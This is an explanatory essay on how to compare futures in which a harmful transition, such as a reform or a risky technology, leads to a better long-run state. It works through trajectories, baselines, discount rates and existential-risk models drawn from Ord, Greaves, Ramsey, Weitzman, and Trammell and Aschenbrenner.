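# Comparing futures in which a harmful transition leads to a better long-run state

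## What is being compared?

A harmful transition makes the world worse for a time but may leave it better in the long run than it would otherwise have been. Revolutions, painful economic reforms, new technologies and disasters that nobody chose can all follow this pattern. Judging such a transition means weighing the early losses against the later gains and estimating how likely those gains are. If someone caused the losses on purpose, it also means asking whether they had any right to do so.

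Several fields contribute to this kind of comparison. Moral philosophers study what makes one future better than another and whose welfare counts. Economists have methods for weighing early losses against later benefits, and forecasting researchers test how far ahead people can predict. Much of the recent philosophy belongs to longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority. Readers who reject that view can still use its tools, because a comparison over thirty years needs the same parts as one over thirty million.

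### Trajectory, baseline and dip

A trajectory is how well things go over time, from now to the end of the period under consideration. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) describe it as the line produced by plotting key attributes of civilisation against time. Choosing the attributes is hard because the usual candidates (population, economic output and quality of life) can move in opposite directions. Someone who cares about total welfare will follow population closely, while someone who cares about the worst-off will look at inequality. Because so many measures are possible, Baum and colleagues leave the vertical axis of their graphs unlabelled.

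In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts value itself on that axis. The height of his curve is instantaneous value, which is how good the state of the world is at one moment, in units of value per year. The area under the curve is the value of the whole trajectory. This assumes that value is at least roughly quantitative, so that adding it up makes sense, and that each piece of value belongs to a particular time. The second assumption excludes some views that people hold, such as the view that we should judge a future by the average welfare of everyone who will ever live. On that view, the contribution of one century depends on who lived in all the others.

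In an invented example, with numbers chosen only for easy arithmetic, a society can stay on path A, which yields 100 units of value a year, or switch to path B, which yields 60 a year for 20 years. After that, path B yields 110 a year if the transition succeeds, or 90 if it fails.

| | Years 1 to 20 | From year 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Path A | 100 a year | 100 a year |
| Path B, success | 60 a year | 110 a year |
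| Path B, failure | 60 a year | 90 a year |

Path A is the baseline, the trajectory one expects without the transition. The dip is the period when the transition's trajectory is below the baseline, and the later state is whatever follows it.

A dip is measured against the baseline, so it can continue even after conditions improve. If path B fails, conditions rise from 60 to 90 in year 21, but they are still below the 100 people would otherwise have had, so the dip lasts as long as the path does. If path B succeeds, the dip ends in year 21, but the society doesn't make up what it lost until later, at the break-even time. The table omits the chance of success and how long the later state lasts, and nobody can rank the two paths without them.

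### The baseline carries its own risks

The flat line at 100 is a simplification. Ord describes the default trajectory as the course history would take if no one intervened, and that course includes wars, discoveries and accidents. It may also end early.

Baum and colleagues sort the possible courses of civilisation into four classes. In a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly similar to how it is now. This still allows considerable change, since the class includes the full range of the United Nations' 2017 population projections, from roughly 9.5 billion to 13.5 billion people in 2100. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events significantly harm civilisation, with extinction as the extreme case. In a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs put civilisation on a fundamentally different course. These could include atomically precise manufacturing, biological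 enhancement of humans, and artificial intelligence that surpasses people in important respects. In an astronomical trajectory, civilisation expands beyond Earth into the accessible parts of the cosmos.

The classes overlap, since a breakthrough may itself cause a catastrophe. A transition that does great harm and then leads to a better state belongs to more than one class. Baum and colleagues sketch paths like this, in which the survivors of a catastrophe regain agriculture, then industry, and eventually reach technological transformation or expand into space. In other paths they sketch, the survivors stay at a low level of development, or hold on for a while and die out.

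Of the four classes, they think only the status quo is unlikely to last. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, and they argue that the record of past extinctions suggests civilisation in its present form would not survive that long. Agriculture and industry each transformed human life, and the present speed of technological and social change suggests to them that another major transformation will come relatively soon. They concede that they may be underestimating how durable the present order is, since it could prove resilient to disasters and the radical technologies could prove out of reach. But they also suspect that people tend to overestimate the robustness of the order they live in.

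For most real decisions, only the historical part of this argument matters, because the fate of the Sun has no bearing on a choice whose effects play out over decades or centuries. The argument gives good reason to doubt that the baseline is safe, but "relatively soon" is too vague to help much in estimating how unsafe it is. Even so, if path A carries some chance of disaster each year, the value of path A should include that chance, just as the value of path B should include the chance of failure. Otherwise, the comparison counts only the dangers of change and treats path A as safe.

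A baseline can also be wrong because it ignores the chance that the transition would have happened anyway. Ord's example is farming, which arose independently in at least five parts of the world. A group that invented it probably only made it happen sooner, so the fair comparison is with a world that took up farming somewhat later. A comparison with a world that never farmed would credit the group with far too much. The right baseline for the industrial revolution is less clear, since scholars disagree about whether it would ever have happened if it had not started the way it did. Its estimated benefit can be enormous or modest depending on which view one takes.

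### Dips that end and dips that may not

After some dips below the baseline, conditions return to it or rise above it, as on path B when the transition succeeds. Other losses are permanent. The clearest example is an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Ord singles out such events partly because they rule out any later recovery. Between these two cases are dips that may become permanent, because the chance to recover may be lost or may never arise.

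Hilary Greaves (2023) describes an in-between case of this kind in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it highly likely to last until humanity dies out. There is about a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it, so the loss is not strictly permanent. Greaves nonetheless thinks the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe, because it moves so much probability from far better futures to far worse ones.

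Making that thought exact requires expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that has a one-half chance of paying 10, and otherwise pays nothing, has an expected value of 5. If path B succeeds with probability p, its expected value is p times the value of the successful trajectory plus (1 − p) times the value of the failed one. Greaves suggests that an existential catastrophe is roughly an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. By that definition, the regime's takeover is an existential catastrophe when it happens, even if the outcome with a 1% chance later occurs.

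The probabilities could be one person's actual degrees of confidence, the degrees of confidence that the available evidence supports, or objective chances that hold whether or not anyone knows them. Greaves leans towards the evidence-based interpretation. The choice matters most when people lack the crucial facts. In another of her cases, the dictatorship is permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else organises resistance and rationally hopes to be free within their lifetimes. They cannot tell a permanent loss from a temporary dip, and a promise that present hardship is temporary does not help them do so.

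Even a loss followed by recovery can be as large as the loss from extinction. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who, this century, creates more people than are expected to live after the year 2200 and tortures them throughout their lives. By 2200 the sadist and the victims are dead and life is back to normal. Greaves says the case is unrealistic, but it shows that the size of a loss doesn't depend only on how long it lasts.

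A permanent loss can also be too modest to count as an existential catastrophe. On path B after failure, for example, the society permanently gets 90 a year where it would have had 100. How much such middling differences matter is disputed. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against a principle proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which says that altruists who give all times equal weight should make reducing existential risk their sole priority. The paper argues that many actions can substantially change the long-term future in other ways. An exclusive focus on existential risk would be justified if the values of the likely futures clustered at two levels, one high and one low. If those values are spread out instead, the difference between a later state of 110 and one of 90 is worth debating.

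### Three separate questions

People who argue about harmful transitions often shift between three questions: whether one trajectory is better than another, whether an event that has already happened turned out for the best, and whether anyone may bring the harm about. The answers can differ for the same case.

Whether one trajectory is better than another is a value judgment that depends partly on whose welfare counts. Suppose that people alive today bear the 20 hard years of path B, and that most of those who would enjoy the 110 a year are not yet born. On an impersonal view, the welfare of people who may or may not come to exist also counts, so their gains are included in the comparison. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for particular people, and many who hold this view take those to be the people alive now. On that reading, gains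 that arrive after everyone alive today has died don't count, except to the extent that people today care about what happens after their deaths, a qualification that Baum and colleagues make.

Counting future people as well does not fully remove the difficulty. Greaves points out that even trivial actions affect which people come to exist, and 20 years of upheaval would do so on a large scale. Many of the people living on path B a century from now would never have existed on path A, so it is hard to say that the transition made them better off than they would otherwise have been. In her sharpest contrast, early extinction is enormously bad if the goodness of a future is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, but it is much less clear how to evaluate it on a person-affecting view.

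Whether a past event turned out for the best depends on what actually followed. Greaves separates judgement by the outcome (*ex post*) from judgement by the prospects beforehand (*ex ante*), and the two can differ greatly. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". No such war came, but that does not make a risk of that size reasonable to run. In an opposite case from Greaves, someone helps a stranger across the road, which alters which people are later born and leads, a century later, to a permanent dictatorship. Judged purely by its outcome, helping the stranger was a catastrophe. She finds that verdict a little strange but not obviously mistaken, since nobody could have foreseen the result and nobody had reason to prevent the act.

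Judging a past transition also requires a baseline. If things improved after a war or a plague, the war or plague may not have caused the improvement, and things might have improved as much or more without it. We can observe only what happened, so we have to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

The value of a trajectory does not determine whether it is morally permissible to cause the harm. Ord limits his framework to considerations of value, leaving out personal freedoms and unbreakable rules. Someone can therefore believe that path B is much better than path A and also that no government may force path B's first 20 years on people who never agreed to them. If an earthquake had put the same society on path B, one could still ask whether the quake turned out for the best, but no one's right to cause it would be in question.

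## How large and lasting must the later improvement be?

In the invented example, path B leaves the society 40 units a year below path A for 20 years, a total loss of 800 units. If the transition succeeds, each later year produces 10 units more than it would have on path A, so making up the loss takes 80 years and path B breaks even at the end of year 100. A later state of 120 units a year would make up the loss in 40 years, while one of 101 would take 800.

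The chance of failure raises the requirement, because after a failure the society goes on losing 10 units a year. If the chance of success is p, the expected difference between B and A from year 21 onwards is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 10(2p − 1), units a year. Over a period of T years, B has the higher expected value only if

10(2p − 1)(T − 20) > 800.

Over 100 years, B breaks even only if success is certain. It needs a success chance above 72% over 200 years and above 54% over 1,000 years, and the requirement approaches 50% as the period grows. The size of the dip doesn't affect this limit, which depends on how the later gain from success compares with the later loss from failure. Even if the dip lost 8,000 units, B would need only slightly better than even odds, given a long enough future. If failure left the society at 70 a year instead of 90, B would need a success chance above 75% however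 long the period was.

By this arithmetic, a lasting improvement outweighs almost any temporary loss if the future is long. Anyone who finds that hard to believe can question whether the improvement would last, whether the future will be that long, or whether value in the distant future should count in full.

### Changes that last

In Ord's general form of this calculation, the value of a future is the area under its curve. The value of a change is therefore the area between the old curve and the new one, counted as negative where the new curve is lower. A future that lasts τ years at an average of v̄ units a year is worth v̄ × τ.

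Many theories of value fit Ord's framework, which requires that value can be added up and assigned to particular times. The total view fits because it takes the goodness of a future to be the sum of everyone's welfare. So does the critical-level view, on which an extra life adds value only if its welfare is above some set level. The framework also allows for theories on which inequality at a given moment is bad, art or knowledge is valuable, or the value of a future is the average welfare of the people alive at each moment, added up over time.

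Measuring a path's value by its area does not work for theories on which the value of one period depends on what happens in others. Ord mentions the view that value depends on the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, and the view that extra people add less value the more people there are across all of history. The method also excludes the view that hardship followed by prosperity is better than the same years in reverse order. Someone who holds that view would value a successful path B at more than its area.

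Greaves notes in *Discounting for climate change* that even a utilitarian would normally work out how well each life goes as a whole and then add up the lives. Adding up moments gives the same answer only if a life is worth the sum of its moments, which is controversial. A person whose whole youth falls inside the dip may lose more than 20 bad years' worth of welfare, and a sum over moments would miss the extra loss. Greaves defends adding up moments on practical grounds, because analysts rarely have the information about whole lives needed to do better.

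Ord then works out the value of four simple changes to the curve. In the table, the end date stays fixed.

| Change | Effect on the curve | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Every later level arrives δt years sooner | (final level − present level) × δt |
| Speed-up | All later history runs faster by a factor γ, slightly above 1 | (final level − average level) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ |
| Gain | Every later year is better by a fixed amount δv | δv × τ |
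| Enhancement | Every later year is better by the same proportion, a factor γ | (γ − 1) × average level × τ |

The opposite of an advancement is a delay, of a speed-up a slow-down, of a gain a loss, and of an enhancement a diminution. The value of a gain grows with the length of the future, while the values of speed-ups and enhancements grow with both its length and its height. The value of an advancement depends only on height. Moving history forward by a year removes one year at the present level and adds one at the final level, while everything in between happens a year earlier. If the present level is 100 and the final level is 110, this one-year advancement is worth 10 units in total, whether the future lasts a thousand years or a million. A gain of 10 units a year is worth 10,000 units over a thousand years.

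Successful B is a temporary loss followed by a gain. It would make up for its early loss sooner if the later improvement were an enhancement and the baseline were rising. Suppose path A grew by 1% a year, and path B were 40% below it for 20 years and 10% above it afterwards. The society would break even in about year 75, rather than in year 100 as it would without growth, because the later percentages apply to larger amounts. But Ord doubts that value can keep growing exponentially over very long periods, even if economies have grown that way for a few centuries.

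His formulas are also meant for small changes. A 40% fall is too large for them, so one has to measure the dip's area directly, as in the example.

An improvement counts as lasting only if it would not have come anyway. Suppose path A would have reached 110 a year at the end of year 60. Successful B is then ahead for only 40 years, so it makes up 400 of the 800 units it lost and never recovers the rest. A transition described as a permanent gain may only be an advancement, which brings forward a gain that would have come later. Ord thinks this is usual with scientific discoveries, since somebody else would have made them eventually. He finds permanence more plausible when something irreplaceable is saved from destruction, or when a society's values are about to be locked in, so that an improvement made beforehand persists.

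A difference can also fade gradually. If the 10-unit lead shrinks by a constant proportion each year, its total value is 10 divided by that proportion. To offset 800 units, it must shrink by less than 1.25% a year, so half of it must remain after about 55 years. Persistence, or how long a difference made now lasts, therefore matters as much as the size of the improvement.

In the same framework, a small change in the chance of survival can outweigh the other effects. Ord considers a society with an 80% chance of surviving a near-term danger. Raising that chance to 81% multiplies the expected value of its future by 81/80, the same gain as an enhancement of 1.25%. In the example, 1,000 years on path A are worth 100,000 units, so one percentage point of survival is worth 1,000 units, more than the dip takes away. For a species that would otherwise last a million years, Ord estimates that advancing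 progress by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near-term danger. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

### When the end comes sooner too

The table assumes a fixed end date. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord shows how the case for faster progress changes without that assumption. He imagines a burst of progress that puts science, technology, the economy and moral norms one year ahead of where they would have been. If quality of life generally rises over time, as a good deal of historical evidence suggests it has, the burst makes people in almost every later year better off.

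If humanity's end comes from outside, as with the death of the Sun or an asteroid impact, speeding up progress by a year doesn't change its date. Humanity then swaps a year at today's level for an extra year at the final level, which may be much higher. But if the end comes from humanity's own development, for instance through an invention that leads to extinction soon after someone makes it, extinction also comes a year earlier. Humanity then loses a year at today's level without gaining one at the final level. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

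Ord does not conclude that progress is bad. If q is the chance that the end date stays fixed, a one-year advancement has positive expected value when q × (final level) exceeds the present level. If the final years are ten times as good as present ones, any chance above 10% is enough. He considers this a promising way to rescue the argument for progress. But it depends on how good life will be at the end of history, which historical research on living standards can't establish.

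Some replies to Ord replace the argument they are meant to defend. Progress might lengthen the future by protecting people from natural disasters. But Ord puts natural extinction risk below 1 in 1,000 per century, which leaves little to gain, and progress seems to have created larger risks. One could instead favour some kinds of progress over others, such as better institutions before more powerful technology. But if advancing everything would be bad and advancing some of it would be good, then advancing only the rest would be worse than advancing everything. Ord's argument concerns only how soon a society develops, so it doesn't challenge the claim that progress is better than stagnation.

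If a society ends earlier after a harmful transition, the lost years can cancel the transition's whole benefit. If the society lasts 1,000 years on either path, a successful B is 9,000 units better than A. At 110 units a year, ending B 82 years earlier would wipe out that surplus. This example assumes the shorter future, whereas more detailed models let the speed of change affect the risk.

### Should later value count for less?

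All the figures so far give a unit of value in year 900 the same weight as a unit in year 1. Economists usually discount, which means multiplying later amounts by a factor that shrinks over time. With continuous discounting at a constant rate r, the factor for year t is e^(−rt).

Over an endless future with discount rate r, the loss from the dip on path B is 40(1 − e^(−20r))/r and the later gains are worth 10e^(−20r)/r. The gains exceed the loss only if e^(−20r) is above 0.8, so B, if it succeeds, beats A only at discount rates below about 1.1% a year. At higher rates no length of future is enough, because the discounted gains add up to a finite sum smaller than the loss.

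| Yearly discount rate | When successful B breaks even | Success chance B needs over an endless future | Later level B needs if success is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 100 | Above 50% | Above 100 |
| 0.1% | Year 104 | Above 54% | Above 100.8 |
| 0.5% | Year 129 | Above 71% | Above 104.2 |
| 1% | Year 237 | Above 94% | Above 108.9 |
| 3% | Never | No chance is high enough | Above 133 |

Governments routinely use discount rates that would rule path B out. In *Policymaking for posterity*, Summers and Zeckhauser (2008) calculate that at 3%, $100 of benefit a century from now is worth less than $6 today. At the 7% that US rules required for some purposes, it is worth roughly ten cents. Whether such rates suit this comparison depends on the reason for discounting.

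One reason is that people expect to become richer, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists combine this with impatience in a formula named after the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

ρ = δ + ηg.

Here ρ is the discount rate for consumption, and δ is pure time preference, the rate at which a benefit loses weight only because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Summers and Zeckhauser quote values that the economist Martin Weitzman offered as easy to remember: 2% for δ, 2% for g, and 2 for η. These give a discount rate of 6% a year, so a dollar received in a century is worth about a third of a cent today.

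The growth term applies to money. Path A and path B are already measured in units of value, so discounting them for growing wealth would count the same effect twice. If the numbers were incomes, adjusting for wealth would make the transition look worse. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, the fall from 100 to 60 lowers welfare more than five times as much as the rise from 100 to 110 raises it, and making up the loss takes 107 years instead of 80. During a dip, g can be negative, and the growth term then gives more weight to later dollars because the people who receive them are poorer.

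Summers and Zeckhauser point out that people will pay more for good health or an unspoiled environment as they get richer. If a transition destroys a wilderness and later delivers cheaper manufactured goods, the value of the lost wilderness may therefore rise with wealth while the value of the goods falls. Greaves notes that the standard model treats everyone alive at a given moment as consuming the same amount. If the dip falls mainly on the poor, the model understates the harm.

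The dispute over δ is moral. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination. Ord also sets δ at zero. He cites experiments in which people choosing for others, such as future generations, were roughly indifferent to when a benefit or cost came. He also sees strong moral reasons to treat people equally regardless of when they live.

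Summers and Zeckhauser imagine two comets, either of which would destroy all sentient life if it hit Earth. Comet A has a 1-in-100 chance of hitting in 100 years, and comet B has a 1-in-10 chance of hitting in 400 years. The government has one missile, which it must use long before either comet returns. They suspect most people would share their intuition and aim at comet B. But at any discount rate above about 0.8% a year, the extra 300 years matter more than the tenfold difference in probability, so the government should aim at comet A. They take this as evidence that people care about the distant future far more than standard discounting allows. But they also see a problem with not discounting at all, since a small loss to every generation for ever would then add up to an infinite loss and outweigh any benefit today.

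The strongest objection to a zero rate is how much it would demand of people now. Capital is productive, so anything people give up today can provide more later, and this could justify unlimited sacrifices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) includes a simple model in which investment returns 5% a year. The entry compares the share of output that a society should save under the assumptions of three economists who wrote about climate change.

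| Economist | Pure time preference δ | η | Share of output to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Nordhaus | 3% | 1 | 40% |
| William Cline | 0 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Nicholas Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 98% |

A society that saves 98% of its output lives on the remaining 2%, a far harsher dip than path B's, and in this model the savings rate is the same however poor the society is. In the table, Cline discounts even less than Stern but asks for a much smaller sacrifice because he uses a higher η. A higher η gives more weight to the poorer, earlier generations. Anyone who finds 98% too high can therefore care more about inequality between generations, without treating later people as less important.

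Positive discount rates can lead to bad results too. In a model where production needs an exhaustible resource, the best plan under discounting lets consumption fall towards zero in the long run, whereas without discounting consumption can rise indefinitely. The economist Tjalling Koopmans concluded from such cases that no one can tell in advance what an ethical principle will require, so people should try out several principles in different possible economies before they settle on a rate. His advice seems right for harmful transitions as well, because using a rate that looks harmless in a formula may mean accepting either endless hardship now or ruin later.

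### The chance that nobody is there to benefit

Even people who reject pure time preference have reason to give later benefits less weight if humanity may not survive to enjoy them. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick allowed for this in the nineteenth-century version of utilitarianism that Ramsey built on. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that civilisation ends now, given that it has survived so far. It has the same effect as a discount rate when calculating expected value. *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2020) starts from Ramsey's condemnation of ordinary discounting.

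If both paths in the example have a constant 0.1% chance of ending each year, each lasts about 1,000 years on average, and B needs a success chance above 54%, as in the row for a discount rate of 0.1%. At 1% a year, B needs 94%. At Ord's upper limit for natural extinction risk, roughly 0.001% a year, the requirement is barely above 50%. The effect of extinction risk therefore depends mostly on how large the human-caused risks are, and people's estimates of those differ by far more than a factor of ten.

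Ord prefers to model survival explicitly rather than include a fixed hazard rate in the discount rate, as the *Stern Review*, the British government's 2007 report on climate change, does. The hazard may change over time or because of people's choices. Using a single rate for both paths assumes that the transition doesn't affect the hazard.

### When nobody knows the right rate

People also disagree about how productive investment will be in a century or two, and so about the rate at which to discount money. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argues that one should average the discount factors implied by the plausible rates, rather than the rates themselves, because the factors are what multiply the benefits.

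Suppose the discount rate will be either 0.5% or 3% forever, with equal probability, so that the average rate is 1.75%. A benefit 300 years away is multiplied by about 0.22 in the low-rate case and about 0.0001 in the high-rate case. The average of these two factors is 0.11, which corresponds to a rate of 0.73% a year. Over 1,000 years the equivalent rate falls to 0.57%, and it keeps falling towards 0.5% over longer periods, because compounding shrinks the high-rate case's contribution to almost nothing.

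Averaging present values across possible discount rates, as Weitzman's method does, can reverse the verdict on a harmful transition. If the units in the example are money, successful B is worth less than A at the average rate of 1.75%. But B's present value is about 1,050 units higher than A's at 0.5% and about 420 lower at 3%, so B is ahead by about 315 units on average and is the better option under Weitzman's method.

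That result depends on converting everything into today's money. If everything is converted into year-100 money instead, amounts grow much faster in the high-rate case than in the low-rate one, and B loses on average. The choice of date should not matter, but here it determines whether B comes out ahead. Gollier (2009), in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate?*, objects that Weitzman simply assumes that a project with a positive expected present value is worth doing. Gollier replaces that assumption with a model of a society that dislikes risk and adjusts its consumption as it learns what investment will return.

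The case for declining rates has nonetheless won wide support. Newell and Pizer (2003), in *Discounting the distant future*, used two centuries of US interest rates to estimate the size of the effect. They found that if future rates are uncertain and tend to stay high or low for a long time, the distant future should be discounted at significantly lower rates than today's. In 2011 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked 12 economists, including Weitzman and Gollier, how to discount for future generations. Cropper, Gollier and colleagues report that the panel agreed that Ramsey's formula is a useful framework and found the theoretical arguments for a declining rate compelling.

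Weitzman's derivation applies to investments that are small relative to the world economy and whose returns are unrelated to how the economy performs overall. A revolution or a global technological upheaval meets neither condition, because it would help determine future growth. His argument is a good reason not to dismiss benefits several centuries away, but it doesn't provide an exact discount rate for a transition that large.

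Ramsey noticed a difficulty with discount rates that vary over time. If people in 1928 discount the first fifty years heavily and later years lightly, they will care almost equally about the years 2000 and 2050. People alive in 2000 will apply the heavy rate to those same fifty years, and may abandon a plan that their grandparents thought best. If the discount rate declines because future rates are unknown, as Weitzman supposes, later generations may also change course, though they would have learned something by then. In either case, if a transition requires 80 years of patience after the dip, people who did not choose it will have to keep it going.

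### Futures without an end

Without discounting, the value of an endless future is usually infinite. Path A and successful B both add up to infinity, so we cannot tell which is better by comparing their totals. Ramsey instead measured how far each path falls short of bliss, his term for the highest rate of enjoyment that a society could reach or get arbitrarily close to. If a path gets close to bliss quickly enough, its shortfalls add up to a finite number, and the best path is the one with the smallest total shortfall.

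Ramsey used the method to work out how much a nation should save. Saving more means less enjoyment now but an earlier arrival at bliss. His rule is that the amount saved each year, multiplied by the value of spending an extra pound, should equal the gap between bliss and the present rate of enjoyment. The economist John Maynard Keynes showed him a short way to derive it. If a nation that saves £z a year spends £1 of it instead, it reaches every later stage 1/z of a year late. It loses 1/z of the yearly gap between bliss and its present enjoyment. At the best rate of saving, this loss equals the value of spending the extra pound.

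In Ramsey's illustration, bliss has a value of 8, and a family with an income of £500 gets a value of 3 from spending £200. At that level of spending, an extra pound is worth about 1/60. The family should save the other £300, because 300/60 equals 5, the gap between its current value and bliss. Ramsey acknowledged that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. His model assumes that no later generation selfishly spends the savings and no disaster destroys them. He considered future wars and earthquakes the most serious omission, and thought that a low interest rate could not account for them, because they destroy the capital as well as the interest.

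If bliss in the example is 110 a year, a successful path B falls short by 50 a year for 20 years and then reaches bliss, so its total shortfall is 1,000. Path A falls short by 10 a year for ever, so its total shortfall is infinite and B is infinitely better. The method cannot rank the paths if B has any chance of being stuck at 90 for ever, because B's expected shortfall is then infinite too. It also cannot rank them if bliss is 120, because neither path ever reaches that level.

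Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker found a more general approach in 1965, the overtaking criterion. It ranks one path above another if, from some date onwards, the first path's yearly running total is always at least as high as the second's. If B succeeds, it overtakes A at the end of year 100 and stays ahead. In expected value, B overtakes A whenever its chance of success is above 50%. At exactly 50%, B stays 800 units behind for ever, so A is better. The criterion gives no verdict if the two totals keep overtaking each other, as they would if conditions on one path endlessly alternated between better and worse than those on the other.

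Overtaking ignores how long the wait is. By this criterion, a permanent improvement of 0.01 units a year would be enough, even though it would take 80,000 years to make up for the dip. Overtaking may also leave no best option. Suppose each extra year of hardship on path B, beyond the first 20, permanently raised the later level by 0.1 units. One more year of hardship would then always produce a net gain eventually, however many years had already passed. But a society that acted on this every year would never leave the dip, and would live at 60 units a year for ever.

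Koopmans and Peter Diamond proved that any method of giving every endless path a numerical score must give some generations less weight than others if it meets two conditions. The score must rise whenever some generation gains and none loses, and very similar paths must get similar scores. The overtaking criterion avoids this result because it ranks paths in pairs without scoring them, which is why it leaves some pairs unranked.

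Ord avoids the problem by considering only futures that end and asking how the results change as the future gets longer. With a fixed end date, the society that can trade extra years of hardship for a higher later level does have a best time to stop. If it will last 1,000 years, the total is highest when the hardship lasts 260 years. If it will last 10,000 years, the best length is 4,760 years, and almost half of all the people who ever live there would spend their lives in hardship for the benefit of the rest.

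## When is a dangerous transition better than staying put?

The calculations so far gave both paths the same hazard rate, but the dangers of making a transition can differ from those of staying put. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risk from transition risk. State risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep large arsenals. Transition risk, such as the risk that the first test of an unfamiliar technology goes wrong, comes from making a change and does not recur once the change is complete.

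Suppose a society has a 0.1% chance each year of destroying itself. It can escape this danger by reaching a more advanced state, which takes 100 years and carries a one-off risk of 3% on arrival. The society has about a 90.5% chance of surviving the 100 years and a 97% chance of surviving the arrival, so its total risk is about 12.2%. Moving twice as fast would cut the dangerous period to 50 years, but suppose it also raised the one-off risk to 8%. The total risk would then be slightly higher, at about 12.5%. Doubling the speed would reduce the total risk only if the one-off risk stayed below about 7.7%.

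A society that never makes the transition avoids the one-off risk, and its total risk after 100 years is only 9.5%. But that total passes 12.2% after about 130 years and keeps rising towards 100%, so over a long enough period staying put is the most dangerous of the three options.

### Why moving faster can reduce the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Write A for the level of technology, δ(A) for the hazard rate at that level, and s(A) for the speed at which technology passes through it. The cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over all time, is then

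H = ∫ δ(A)/s(A) dA,

and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is e^(−H).

Doubling the speed through some range of technology halves the time spent at each level, so that range adds half as much to H. This is true even if the levels ahead are more dangerous than the present one. In this model, the acceleration still makes survival more likely, because it removes some dangerous years without adding any. People living at the time may conclude the opposite, because the hazard rate rises sooner.

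The argument only works if the future eventually becomes safe. If the hazard rate does not fall towards zero, H is infinite and a catastrophe eventually happens, however fast technology advances. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make an infinite H finite, but a temporary burst of progress cannot. Suppose the hazard in each period is 1 divided by the technology level. If the level rises through 1, 2, 3 and so on, the hazards add up without limit. If it rises through 1, 4, 9 and so on, they add up to about 1.6, and the society has roughly a one-in-five chance of lasting indefinitely.

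Permanent stagnation, by contrast, keeps the hazard rate at a positive level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but humanity would live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers of the past century again. If such shocks kept happening, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

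Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, regardless of when. The timing matters if the future never becomes safe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth and extinction risk, includes a scenario in which the hazard rate rises linearly with the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth raises it by the same amount every year. Suppose it starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points a year. Extinction is eventually certain whether or not growth continues, so by their measure stopping growth changes nothing. But a society would last 1,000 years on average if it stopped growing at the start, compared with about 116 if it kept growing.

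The model also assumes that everything that affects the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample, in which dangerous technology builds up while a separate set of safety policies and tools improves on a fixed timetable. Accelerating the technology then brings each danger forward to a time when the protection against it is weaker, and a large enough acceleration reduces the chance of survival to zero.

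### Wealth and spending on safety

None of this gives a reason to expect a safer future. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people who believe in a "time of perils", a uniquely dangerous period that humanity has to get through once, have mostly asserted the idea without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer with an economic argument that richer societies will give up more to be safe.

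In their second model, a society with technology level A could consume A, but it chooses to consume only a fraction x of that. It gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky production processes or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. Consumption is C = Ax, and the hazard rate is

δ = kA^α x^β,

where k is a constant, α is above zero, and β is larger than both α and 1. For a fixed x, better technology always makes the world more dangerous. But because β is larger than α, a society can use part of its new wealth to more than offset the new danger. Take α = 1 and β = 2, and let technology become 16 times as productive while the society cuts x to one-eighth of its old value. Consumption doubles, and the hazard rate falls to a quarter.

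A poor society has little reason to make such a cut, because extra consumption is worth a great deal to it and the future it would protect is worth less. As the society gets richer, extra consumption becomes less valuable and the future more valuable, so under the best policy the hazard rate can rise at first and fall later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. If the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough with wealth, the hazard rate falls fast enough for H to be finite, even when the planner discounts the future.

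Faster growth helps more here than in the first model. It makes people richer sooner, and richer people spend more on safety. People who expect a better future also have more reason to protect it now, so the hazard rate can fall even before anyone gets richer.

All this assumes a planner who acts for society as a whole. In practice, a country or company that takes a risk may keep most of the profit while everyone shares the danger, and wealth doesn't remove that incentive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that extreme enough policy failures would reverse their result. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists lack of coordination as one thing that could keep the hazard rate from starting to fall.

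### When haste adds to the danger

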